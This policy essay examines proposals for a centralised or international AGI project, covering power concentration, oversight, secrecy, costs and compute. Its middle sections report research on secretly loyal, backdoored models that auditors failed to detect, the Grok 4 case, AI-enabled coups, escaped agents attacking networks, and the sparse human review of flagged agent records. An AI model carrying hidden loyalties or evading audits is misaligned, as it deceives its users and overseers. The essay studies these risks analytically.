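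The allies have the clearest reason to join. If the United States built AGI alone, they would have little influence over it and might eventually lose their independence. They would also give up less than the United States or China, because few have companies that train frontier models. Their main alternative is a bilateral deal for access to American AI, which would cost less but give them no say in how the project used its most advanced systems. After Washington's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they might doubt that such a deal would last.

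China would gain much less. For giving up independent frontier training, it would receive the benefits of good standing, including about 1 per cent of the equity. The offers of access to models and trade are fairly credible because members could deliver both from the start. The promise to respect China's sovereignty would matter more, but the draft treaty has no way to enforce it. Losing AI trade would also be a weak penalty for China, which has its own models and chip industry.

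The companies would have conflicting interests. The one that won the development contract could work on much larger training runs, with government help to obtain chips, electricity and building permits. The enterprise would own the resulting models, although a two-thirds vote could transfer commercial rights to a company. Companies that lost the contract could buy only non-voting shares and could no longer freely train frontier models. A company that was falling behind or running out of money might welcome this arrangement, but the market leader would have good reason to resist it.

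The market would not necessarily force AI companies to combine into a single project. According to Forethought, if AGI brought in more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and still cover their costs. A government that wanted a single project would therefore probably have to pay the companies generously to join or compel them to.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed to much more modest steps. During President Xi's visit to Washington in late September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about dangerous incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called them the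 "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese government said the next exchange would take place in November, while the White House said "by November", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The agreement was part of a wider attempt to improve relations. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that the summit also produced a deal to reduce tariffs, and that the two countries had earlier extended their trade truce two months past 10 November. A new trade dispute could therefore interrupt the AI talks.

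In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that before the channel could work, each government would have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought they would be likely to use it if an AI agent broke into computer systems in either country. In the United States, Trump's Super Intelligence Force was still reviewing how the government learns of such breaches.

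On 11 November the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the United States had established the dialogue and the two countries were setting up a direct channel. Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. These steps could build some of the trust that Katzke and Futerman consider necessary, but they do not limit anyone's training runs or create a joint project.

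Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations can currently support. VOA reported that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, and that Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead. Both governments would therefore have to change their positions substantially before a joint laboratory could include China.

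The channel could be useful even without such a change. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese network, China might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. But China would have to believe the warning. That would be harder if the two countries were already sabotaging each other's AI projects, because either could blame a deliberate attack on an escaped AI.

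## Who controls the project and what limits its power

A central project could keep out spies, stay ahead of its rivals and still do great harm if the people in charge used it to take power. Hadshar and Davidson think this is the main argument against merging the Western AI companies. They say the overall effect of a merger is very unclear, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power to an extreme degree.

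### How one project gathers power

Competing companies monitor one another. Each employs people who could recognise that a rival was hiding a dangerous capability or had built its own interests into a model, and each has a commercial reason to say so. A merged project would have no rivals. Journalists, courts and legislators could still investigate it, but most of the experts they would need would work for the project.

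Competition also gives more people access to advanced AI, because companies that want customers have to sell good models soon and at a reasonable price. A monopoly could charge more or keep its best systems for itself. Losing access to today's chatbots might be a minor loss, but Hadshar and Davidson are considering much stronger systems, and people without access to those could lose most of their influence over their own future.

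The project would also grow closer to the government. A president has only so much time, so a government can't work as closely with each of five companies as it could with one. A single project would gain access to state money, intelligence and force, and the state would lose independent sources of advice about AI. In the United States, Trump's Super Intelligence Force already oversees the government's dealings with AI companies, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead*. But the companies are still separate and can oppose the government in public, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

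### Coups and secret loyalties

A leader who tries to seize a government normally needs many people to obey orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden argue that a leader with enough capable AI systems might no longer depend on soldiers and officials who could refuse.

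The systems might serve that leader openly or secretly. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without its users, operators or auditors knowing. That actor could be a foreign state, a company executive or anyone else with enough influence over the model's training.

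There is no public proof that a company has deliberately built such a loyalty into a product. The nearest case is xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 turned out to look up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the same researchers, xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

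The summary also describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models to favour a chosen party under specific conditions. Under realistic conditions, auditors who could only question the models from outside could not tell them from ordinary ones. Asking a model directly about its loyalty never revealed it, even when the auditors knew roughly what to look for. These loyalties were narrow, and it is still unclear whether anyone could train a model to look for any opportunity to help the party it secretly favoured.

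Prevention therefore looks more promising than detection. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that nobody should be able to make secret or unauthorised changes to a model's weights, training data or training systems. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* would apply such controls to executives too. It also advises governments to buy AI from several suppliers and to get their testing tools from someone other than the developer. A project with an exclusive right to build advanced AI would leave a government with one supplier, and perhaps with nobody else able to build good testing tools. If the project used its own AI to check new models, and that AI had a hidden loyalty, it could protect the same loyalty in the new models.

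### The power that companies already hold

Having several companies build advanced AI does not by itself spread power widely, because a few executives and large shareholders control the leading ones. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger because AI will shape the information people receive. His warning applies to a dominant company as much as to a state laboratory.

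Sharma and Monalisa argue in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that governments increasingly exercise authority through systems that private companies build, and that voters cannot remove those companies as they can a government.

Public ownership of a powerful technology also has precedents. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the US government's factories at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River and lease the dam there, promising cheap fertiliser and a million jobs. Kim, in *AI’s power boom needs a public safeguard*, recalls that Congress turned him down and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, which kept the power in public hands. Congress could control the Authority because the Authority sold electricity to one region and could not defy the state, but a superintelligence project might be able to.

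Laws on budgets, audits and public records can bind a government laboratory more tightly than a company, but many have exceptions for national security. A classified project could combine a company's privacy with a state's power to coerce, which would be worse than either alone. The argument for a public body is therefore strongest when most of its work is open to inspection.

### The first project as a world government

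Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the extreme case. Whoever builds AGI has to decide which principles it will follow, and the most obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to make the final decision. If an intelligence explosion then produced superintelligence before anyone else could catch up or intervene, the board would control systems that might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival. Nobody could force the board to give up this power, though it could choose to, for example by publishing the model weights.

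Forethought admits this is speculative. Progress might slow, competitors might catch up, or a misaligned AI might take control instead. The risk depends on the speed and length of an intelligence explosion, and on whether the project needs outsiders' help to carry it out.

A private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more force and could take it over. Forethought still thinks this possibility is a reason to prefer a government-led project. Corporate boards have no experience of governing a country. A chief executive could outwit the board, make a deal with it or ignore it, and even if the chief executive obeyed the board, the largest shareholders would be in charge of the world. Forethought also expects a government to seize a private project eventually, but in haste and without its allies.

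The scenario also favours a project shared by several democracies, since the others could resist if one member became authoritarian. It also favours temporary governing terms like Intelsat's. Forethought holds these views weakly, and claims only that the possibility of an accidental world government makes such features more attractive.

However, shared control can weaken external checks on a project. Other countries might restrain a project owned by one government by threatening war, or by withholding chipmaking equipment until they received the weights. Forethought notes that this would be less likely with a coalition, which would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. A coalition is therefore safer than a national project only if its members can restrain one another, whether by Intelsat-style votes, split weights or some other means.

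### Countries without a vote

Most of the world's people live in countries that would have no say in such a coalition, although its decisions might bind them permanently. India has long objected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds. The treaty recognises only countries that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers, and Indian officials have called this "nuclear apartheid". A coalition that fixed its members' votes before AGI arrived would also use a cutoff date to decide who holds power, and MacAskill's list of founders would again exclude India. Fixed votes could also become less fair as populations changed, as Forethought acknowledges.

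The benefits and promises Forethought would offer these countries would not fully answer the objection. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never interferes. A country that relied on the coalition's good intentions would be unfree in this sense, however much money it received. Forethought warns that fear of a world government would give outsiders another reason to steal weights, cut corners on safety or attack the project.

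Temporary terms would not help non-member countries much, because under MacAskill's plan only members would negotiate the permanent ones. The founders could reserve seats for other countries in those later talks without slowing the project in the meantime. They would still have to decide what to offer authoritarian governments, to which Forethought is reluctant to give formal power. The present arrangement is no fairer to other countries, which have no vote in American companies or over the American laws that govern those companies.

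### Whether the limits would hold

Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that they think could reliably restrain a central project. They ask what would stop it from ignoring its checks and balances once it became hugely powerful. Competition constrains a company even if its managers object, but a government can cancel a policy that limits the project. A limit is more likely to last if the project needs the overseer's help to operate, or if outsiders already hold something that the project cannot take back.

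A board with legal authority over an organisation can still fail to control it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, as it had the right to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor, and within five days the company had agreed to bring Altman back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. According to RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the White House accord also relies on company boards, whose committees are to receive the auditors' reports and make sure managers fix any problems.

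Hastings-Woodhouse's board would be stronger because courts could enforce its decisions. But if AI agents did most of the work, a leader who controlled them could ignore the board and would not need any staff who objected. The board would be harder to ignore if the largest models could not run without its members' active consent, but with current chips, the government hosting them might still be able to run the models without it.

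Regular reports on what the project's models can do would let outsiders spot dangers early. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies now choose when to disclose how much of their AI research they have handed over to AI agents, and that each uses its own measures. It proposes a common standard for reports to the government, the public or both. If the government owned the project, reporting only to the government would add little independent scrutiny, so other countries, legislators and outside scientists would need to see the reports too.

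A project stronger than its overseers could lie in these reports or stop publishing them. If the reports were due on fixed dates, a missed one would at least be a warning. For that warning to come in time, the reports would have to cover models the project used only internally, because those are usually the most capable.

A lie is more likely to be discovered if staff can safely expose it. American law gives intelligence staff a route to Congress, but it runs through officials the president can dismiss. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general judged the complaint urgent, which would normally have required the acting director of national intelligence to send it to Congress within seven days. He withheld it for weeks, and Congress found out only because the inspector general disclosed its existence. Trump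 later dismissed the inspector general. An international project could let staff report to any member's government, so that no single government could suppress a complaint.

Whistleblowing also depends on people who know what is going on. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work in November 2026. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all records. Legal protection for staff would do little if a project had handed most of its research to agents that took their orders from a few leaders.

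Hadshar and Davidson also suggest limits on how the project uses its power, such as restricting its right to earn money and banning it from advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. A ban on earning would be useful because the project would have to keep asking legislators for funds. But it would rule out MacAskill's enterprise, which has to pay a return to its investors. Accountants could spot the purchase of a newspaper, but an AI that advised officials every day could gradually steer them towards decisions that suited its owners without anyone noticing. Control through funding would also weaken if the project could produce most of what it needed itself.

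Another rule would make the leading project sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grew threefold a year, buyers would be about two years behind. In MacAskill's scenario of 100,000-fold progress in a year, they would be about ten weeks behind, although the difference in capability might be just as large. This limit would hold up better than the others if the project later wanted to abandon it, because the project could not take back weights it had already sold. But it also could not recall a model that proved dangerous, and every buyer would be another target for thieves.

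A sunset clause ends a project's powers on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew them. The Roman Republic had a similar rule for dictators, who were appointed in emergencies and normally had to step down within six months. For centuries they did. By the first century BC, however, many soldiers relied on their generals for land and rewards and felt less loyalty to the state. Sulla became dictator without a time limit, though he later resigned, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life. An expiry date for an AI project could fail in the same way if the project's systems were loyal to its leaders. It would be more likely to work if the project's chips stopped running unless several governments renewed their licences, and if the host country could not alter the chips.

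### Centralising only pre-training

Hadshar and Davidson suggest another limit, which is to give a central project only the most dangerous part of the work. It would pre-train the models and test them for catastrophic risks. It could also do the further training that these tasks required, such as turning a model into an agent for AI research. Several private companies, perhaps more than five, would then adapt the models, build products and sell access.

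The project would be the only Western organisation able to make a fundamentally stronger model, so it would have no Western rival to race. Customers could still choose between companies competing on price. The project could not charge consumers monopoly prices or use its profits to influence politics. The companies it supplies would have the money and knowledge to protest if it broke its rules, although they might hesitate to annoy their only supplier.

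The plan depends on a clear boundary between pre-training and what follows. Much of a model's ability now comes from later training, especially its ability to do long tasks and research. If companies could do unlimited further training, they might race one another to create dangerous capabilities that the project's tests had never covered. If the project did the further training too, it would again control very powerful finished systems.

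Even under a strict division, the project would have the newest model before anyone else and the skill to turn it into research agents. Breaking the rules would therefore take little preparation, and inspectors would have to watch what the project did with its models internally. The companies would also need either the weights, which would create more targets for thieves, or remote access, which would let the project cut off any company it disliked. The plan is better than an ordinary monopoly because more people would benefit from the models and notice if the supply stopped. It would do less to prevent a coup, since a small group could still have the strongest systems to itself.

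### Secrecy and oversight

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2025 that training AGI in secret would be both unsafe and unethical. A small group under pressure would have to judge whether its AI was under control, while most of the world's experts would not know there was anything to check. The same people would also learn what the AI could do before the public or most of the government did, and could decide how to use it before anyone else could object.

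The Manhattan Project shows that secrecy can shut out even legitimate overseers. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in military spending, asked about a large plant in Washington State. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

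But a central project cannot publish its training methods without helping rivals and weakening any cap on outside training. Kokotajlo wants more limited disclosure. In 2024 he and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that developers disclose new capabilities, the goals and rules they train into their models, and their safety cases, and that whistleblowers have legal protection. None of this requires a project to publish its weights, and a safety case can leave out many details of how the developers trained the model.

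The US government made a similar division in August 1945. Within a week of Hiroshima it published the Smyth Report, which explained the physics of the bomb but left out much of the engineering. Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote it, said citizens needed the information to decide policy wisely. The Soviet Union translated the report and learned from it, so even limited openness had a drawback. The report also came too late for the public to influence the decision to use the bomb.

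Some details of a safety case would have to stay secret, but a few outsiders with security clearances could examine them. These outsiders would need access to the project, but they would also need protection from it. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly gained access to computers that Senate staff were using to investigate its interrogation programme. A superintelligence project could spy on its overseers far more easily, so they would need their own computers and experts, and preferably AI that the project had not built.

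How much the project could reveal would also depend on its rivals. A national project racing China would have a strong motive to hide a breakthrough, because the news might make China speed up or attack. A worldwide monopoly like MAGIC could announce new capabilities more safely if the ban on outside development was working. But under MAGIC's rules, staff who broke their non-disclosure agreements would face prison, so it would be hard for anyone inside to challenge a false announcement.

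## Whether a public project could stay at the frontier

A laboratory with a worldwide exclusive right to build advanced AI, such as MAGIC, would have no legal competitors, so it could take ten years over work that companies would finish in one. It would still have to stay ahead of any secret project, and its staff would need to understand the strongest models that companies had already sold. Good researchers would therefore matter more to it than having the largest data centre.

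A public project without an exclusive right has to keep up with companies that replace their best models within months. If a bridge-powers partnership fell a year behind, its members would go back to buying American or Chinese AI. MacAskill's enterprise would be partly protected from this competition because its ban would bind its members, but it would need a long lead over China before it could risk pausing.

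### The cost of keeping up

Popa-Fabre and colleagues projected what the leading developers would spend up to 2028. They estimated that in 2025 the most expensive training run cost about $0.5 billion, including hardware and electricity but not staff, and the hardware for the most expensive cluster cost $3 billion. They assumed that these costs would keep growing at their past rates, 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters. The training run would then cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cluster hardware would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028.

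A year later, the first projection looks too high and the second much too low. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, in which the most expensive known training run still cost only hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies disclose little about their newest models, so the data may be missing a more expensive run.

Clusters have become far more expensive. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, can supply 1,246 megawatts to its computers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build, which suggests that Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion. Even if only half of that went on computing hardware, the hardware would still have cost more than Popa-Fabre and colleagues expected for 2028.

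A government that budgeted only for a training run and a cluster would fall behind. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that a tenth of this went to the final training runs of its released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and basic research. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, including the cost of serving its users. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

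Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the construction. At the end of October, they expected to invest a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they expected in January, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 is about 200 times the yearly pledges to Europe's EFAI laboratory.

Governments could afford a much larger project. The six G7 countries other than the United States have a combined GDP of roughly $20 trillion. If they spent 0.4 per cent of it, as the United States did at the peak of the Manhattan Project, they would have $80 billion a year. But American investment in data centres, computers and networks reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

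Public funding would matter more if private funding ran short. Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. A government could keep building through a slump, when chips would be cheaper and companies would be advancing more slowly.

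A government could also save money by staying a few months behind the leading developers, because a developer that learns what worked for them can skip many of their failed experiments. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. China's six leading AI firms, which produce some of those open-weight models, earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But a public laboratory that aimed only to follow the leaders would have to explain why its members should not download an open-weight model instead.

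### How much computing power a project could gather

In October 2025, Popa-Fabre and colleagues counted AI computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. Their figures come from a database of known clusters, which leaves out most of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, more than Popa-Fabre and colleagues counted in the whole United States.

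The United States has more computing power than China, but the older figures understate China's total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, which it says would be about a third of the country's computing power. That implies a total of about two million, nearly nine times the earlier count.

An American project could start by combining the leading companies' computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each company used in December 2025.

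| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together the companies had about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that merging their computing power would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. However, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. A merged project would have to cut those customers off or do its research with much less than the total.

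Berg and Ho also consider a much larger project that takes over most private AI computing power and spends as heavily as the Apollo programme. They estimate that it could have 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. It could then complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, which would be about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

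The number of chips looks attainable. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which would be about 14 million H100 equivalents, and chip sales are still growing fast. Electricity is a bigger problem. Berg and Ho thought the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, but at Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing it would need about 23. More efficient chips would reduce that figure, but the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) will have only 2.3 gigawatts on completion in 2028. The project would probably have to spread its largest run over several sites, which the draft SL5 security standard would make very difficult.

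Berg and Ho name two other obstacles. Developers need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

The bridge powers are much further behind. Popa-Fabre and colleagues rely on five of the EU's planned gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips by 2027. If each gigafactory had 100,000 chips, each as powerful as 2.5 H100s, all five together would have less computing power than Colossus 2 has now.

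Delay could leave a public project far behind, because the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a site designed to match today's largest but opened three years from now would have about a thirty-fifth of the computing power of the largest site by then. Growth will probably slow, judging by the sites now under construction, but a public project would still need to build about as quickly as the companies do.

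### Staff and managers

Computing power does not guarantee a leading model. Popa-Fabre and colleagues note that Meta seemed to struggle to reach the frontier despite plentiful chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. SpaceX's AI business built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months, yet in 2026 it agreed to rent all of that site and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

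A government could afford the researchers' salaries. Paying the roughly 5,000 researchers at the top companies $2 million each would cost $10 billion a year, a fifth of OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026. The obstacle is political, because ordinary US civil service pay is capped below $200,000. Contractors with their own pay scales already run Los Alamos and most other national laboratories, so a public project would not have to use civil service rates. It would still have to compensate researchers for giving up company shares that might make them rich.

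Security rules could shrink the pool of candidates. A top-secret clearance in the United States often takes more than six months, and non-citizens normally cannot get one. Although many foreign-born researchers at American companies have become citizens, many have not. Governments can bend such rules in an emergency. For example, Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

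Good management may be harder to achieve. How fast a laboratory advances depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which ideas to drop, how to fix a failing training run and how teams share what they learn. Critics of a merger therefore expect a single project to be run less well than the best of several competing companies.

Suppose the speeds of five equally funded teams follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the average. The fastest team will then be, on average, about 23 per cent faster than a typical team. A merged project with average managers would lose that advantage, although its greater computing power might more than make up for the loss.

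The government could hire the best company to run the project, as MacAskill suggests, but today's leader may not be the best choice a few years later. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and a government that merged the industry soon afterwards might well have put Google in charge. But it was OpenAI, then a much smaller organisation, that made the bet on scale that led to ChatGPT. If a merged project made the wrong bet, there would be no competitor whose results could reveal the mistake.

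A single project can try several methods at once. General Groves paid for different ways of making bomb material because nobody knew which would work best. An AI project could also keep rival teams, provided its leaders were willing to close the weaker ones.

### Public projects that ran late and public projects that delivered

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) compares the costs of several large public projects. Its figures for the Manhattan Project and Apollo are what the same share of GDP would have been worth in 2020.

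| Project | Cost per year | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About $80 billion at its peak | 3.5 years |
| Apollo | About $80 billion at its peak | 8 years |
| International Space Station | $11 billion to $15 billion | 10 years |
| ITER fusion reactor | Just under $2 billion | 12 years planned |
| Large Hadron Collider | About $475 million | About 10 years |
| Human Genome Project | About $400 million | 13 years |

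ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, is the clearest warning of the delays an international AI laboratory could face. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed in 2006 to build it in France and expected to switch it on in 2016. The schedule announced in 2024 postpones the start of research to 2034 and the main fusion experiments to 2039.

One cause is how the members divided the work. Each wanted its own industry to gain experience, so they contribute mostly parts instead of money. Engineers then had to repair sections of the reactor's main vessel because the edges to be welded did not match the design.

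The bridge-powers partnership would also accept contributions in kind. Standard chips are easier to combine than custom-made reactor parts, but members could still lose months arguing over who hosts a data centre. Requiring members' companies to bid competitively, as Intelsat did, would reduce the problem.

The Human Genome Project is more encouraging because it kept pace with a private competitor. In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would read the human genome in three years. The public project, led by the United States and Britain, brought its own deadline forward, and the two announced rough drafts together in June 2000. The public project finished in 2003, two years ahead of its original plan, and published its data for anyone to use. But the project needed far less money than frontier AI does, and both sides could buy similar sequencing machines.

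Governments can also speed up companies without replacing them. In 2020 the American programme Operation Warp Speed backed several Covid-19 vaccines and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Regulators authorised the first two within seven months of its launch. Staff stayed at their companies, and officials did not have to pick a single vaccine in advance.

### Whether more money would bring AGI sooner

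Levin and Maas argue that a crash programme works only once scientists know roughly what remains to be done. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear physics and would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. By 1942 physicists had divided the work into problems, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, that different teams could tackle at the same time. Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway".

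"Roadmap to a Roadmap" uses "runway" to mean a period when the path to AGI is clear enough that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could greatly speed up its development. It describes three possibilities: the field might still be approaching the runway, it might already be on it without everyone realising, or there might be no runway because the last step turns out to be a cheap and unexpected discovery. In 2020, the paper presented the first as the most likely.

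They suggest six signs that a field has reached this stage:

- researchers have a list of smaller problems whose solutions would add up to AGI;
- they can predict how much progress a given amount of computing power or data will buy;
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare flashes of insight;
- several approaches can go ahead in parallel;
- experiments give quick results;
- well-informed companies and governments behave as if the goal is within reach.

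AI shows most of these signs much more clearly than it did in 2020. Compute made up about 70 per cent of Anthropic's spending in 2025, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Developers run many experiments in parallel, and can often forecast how a larger training run will improve a model's accuracy at predicting text. It is harder to forecast when a model will be able to do a particular job, and researchers do not agree on what AGI still requires.

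Companies' behaviour has changed the most. Levin and Maas observed in 2020 that no AI laboratory had an annual budget of even a few billion dollars, and reasoned that technology companies would be investing far more if AGI were close. These companies now do invest far more, but that is weaker evidence that AGI is close than it seems, because much of the money pays for computers that serve existing customers, who would need them even if AGI were decades away.

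Governments have also misjudged how hard advanced AI is to build. Levin and Maas cite the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of something like AGI. Researchers at the time had only a primitive idea of what it would take.

If a concentrated effort could now greatly speed up the development of advanced AI, companies are already making one. Levin and Maas defined a government sprint as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which they thought only a few rich states could afford. In 2020, $80 billion was nearly 7,000 times the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3. Ten times OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 would be $500 billion, about 1.6 per cent of American GDP and four times the Manhattan Project's share. A hundred times the commitment would be about a sixth of GDP. The United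 States could still gain something by pooling the companies' chips, but it can no longer multiply the effort as it did in 1942.

Safety research may be at a much earlier stage. Nobody has divided the problem of proving a superintelligent system safe into parts that thousands of engineers could solve. Extra money could pay for more tests and researchers but might not produce the missing ideas any sooner. A project with an exclusive right could wait for those ideas if the ban held, while one that had to stay at the frontier would have to decide whether to continue without them.
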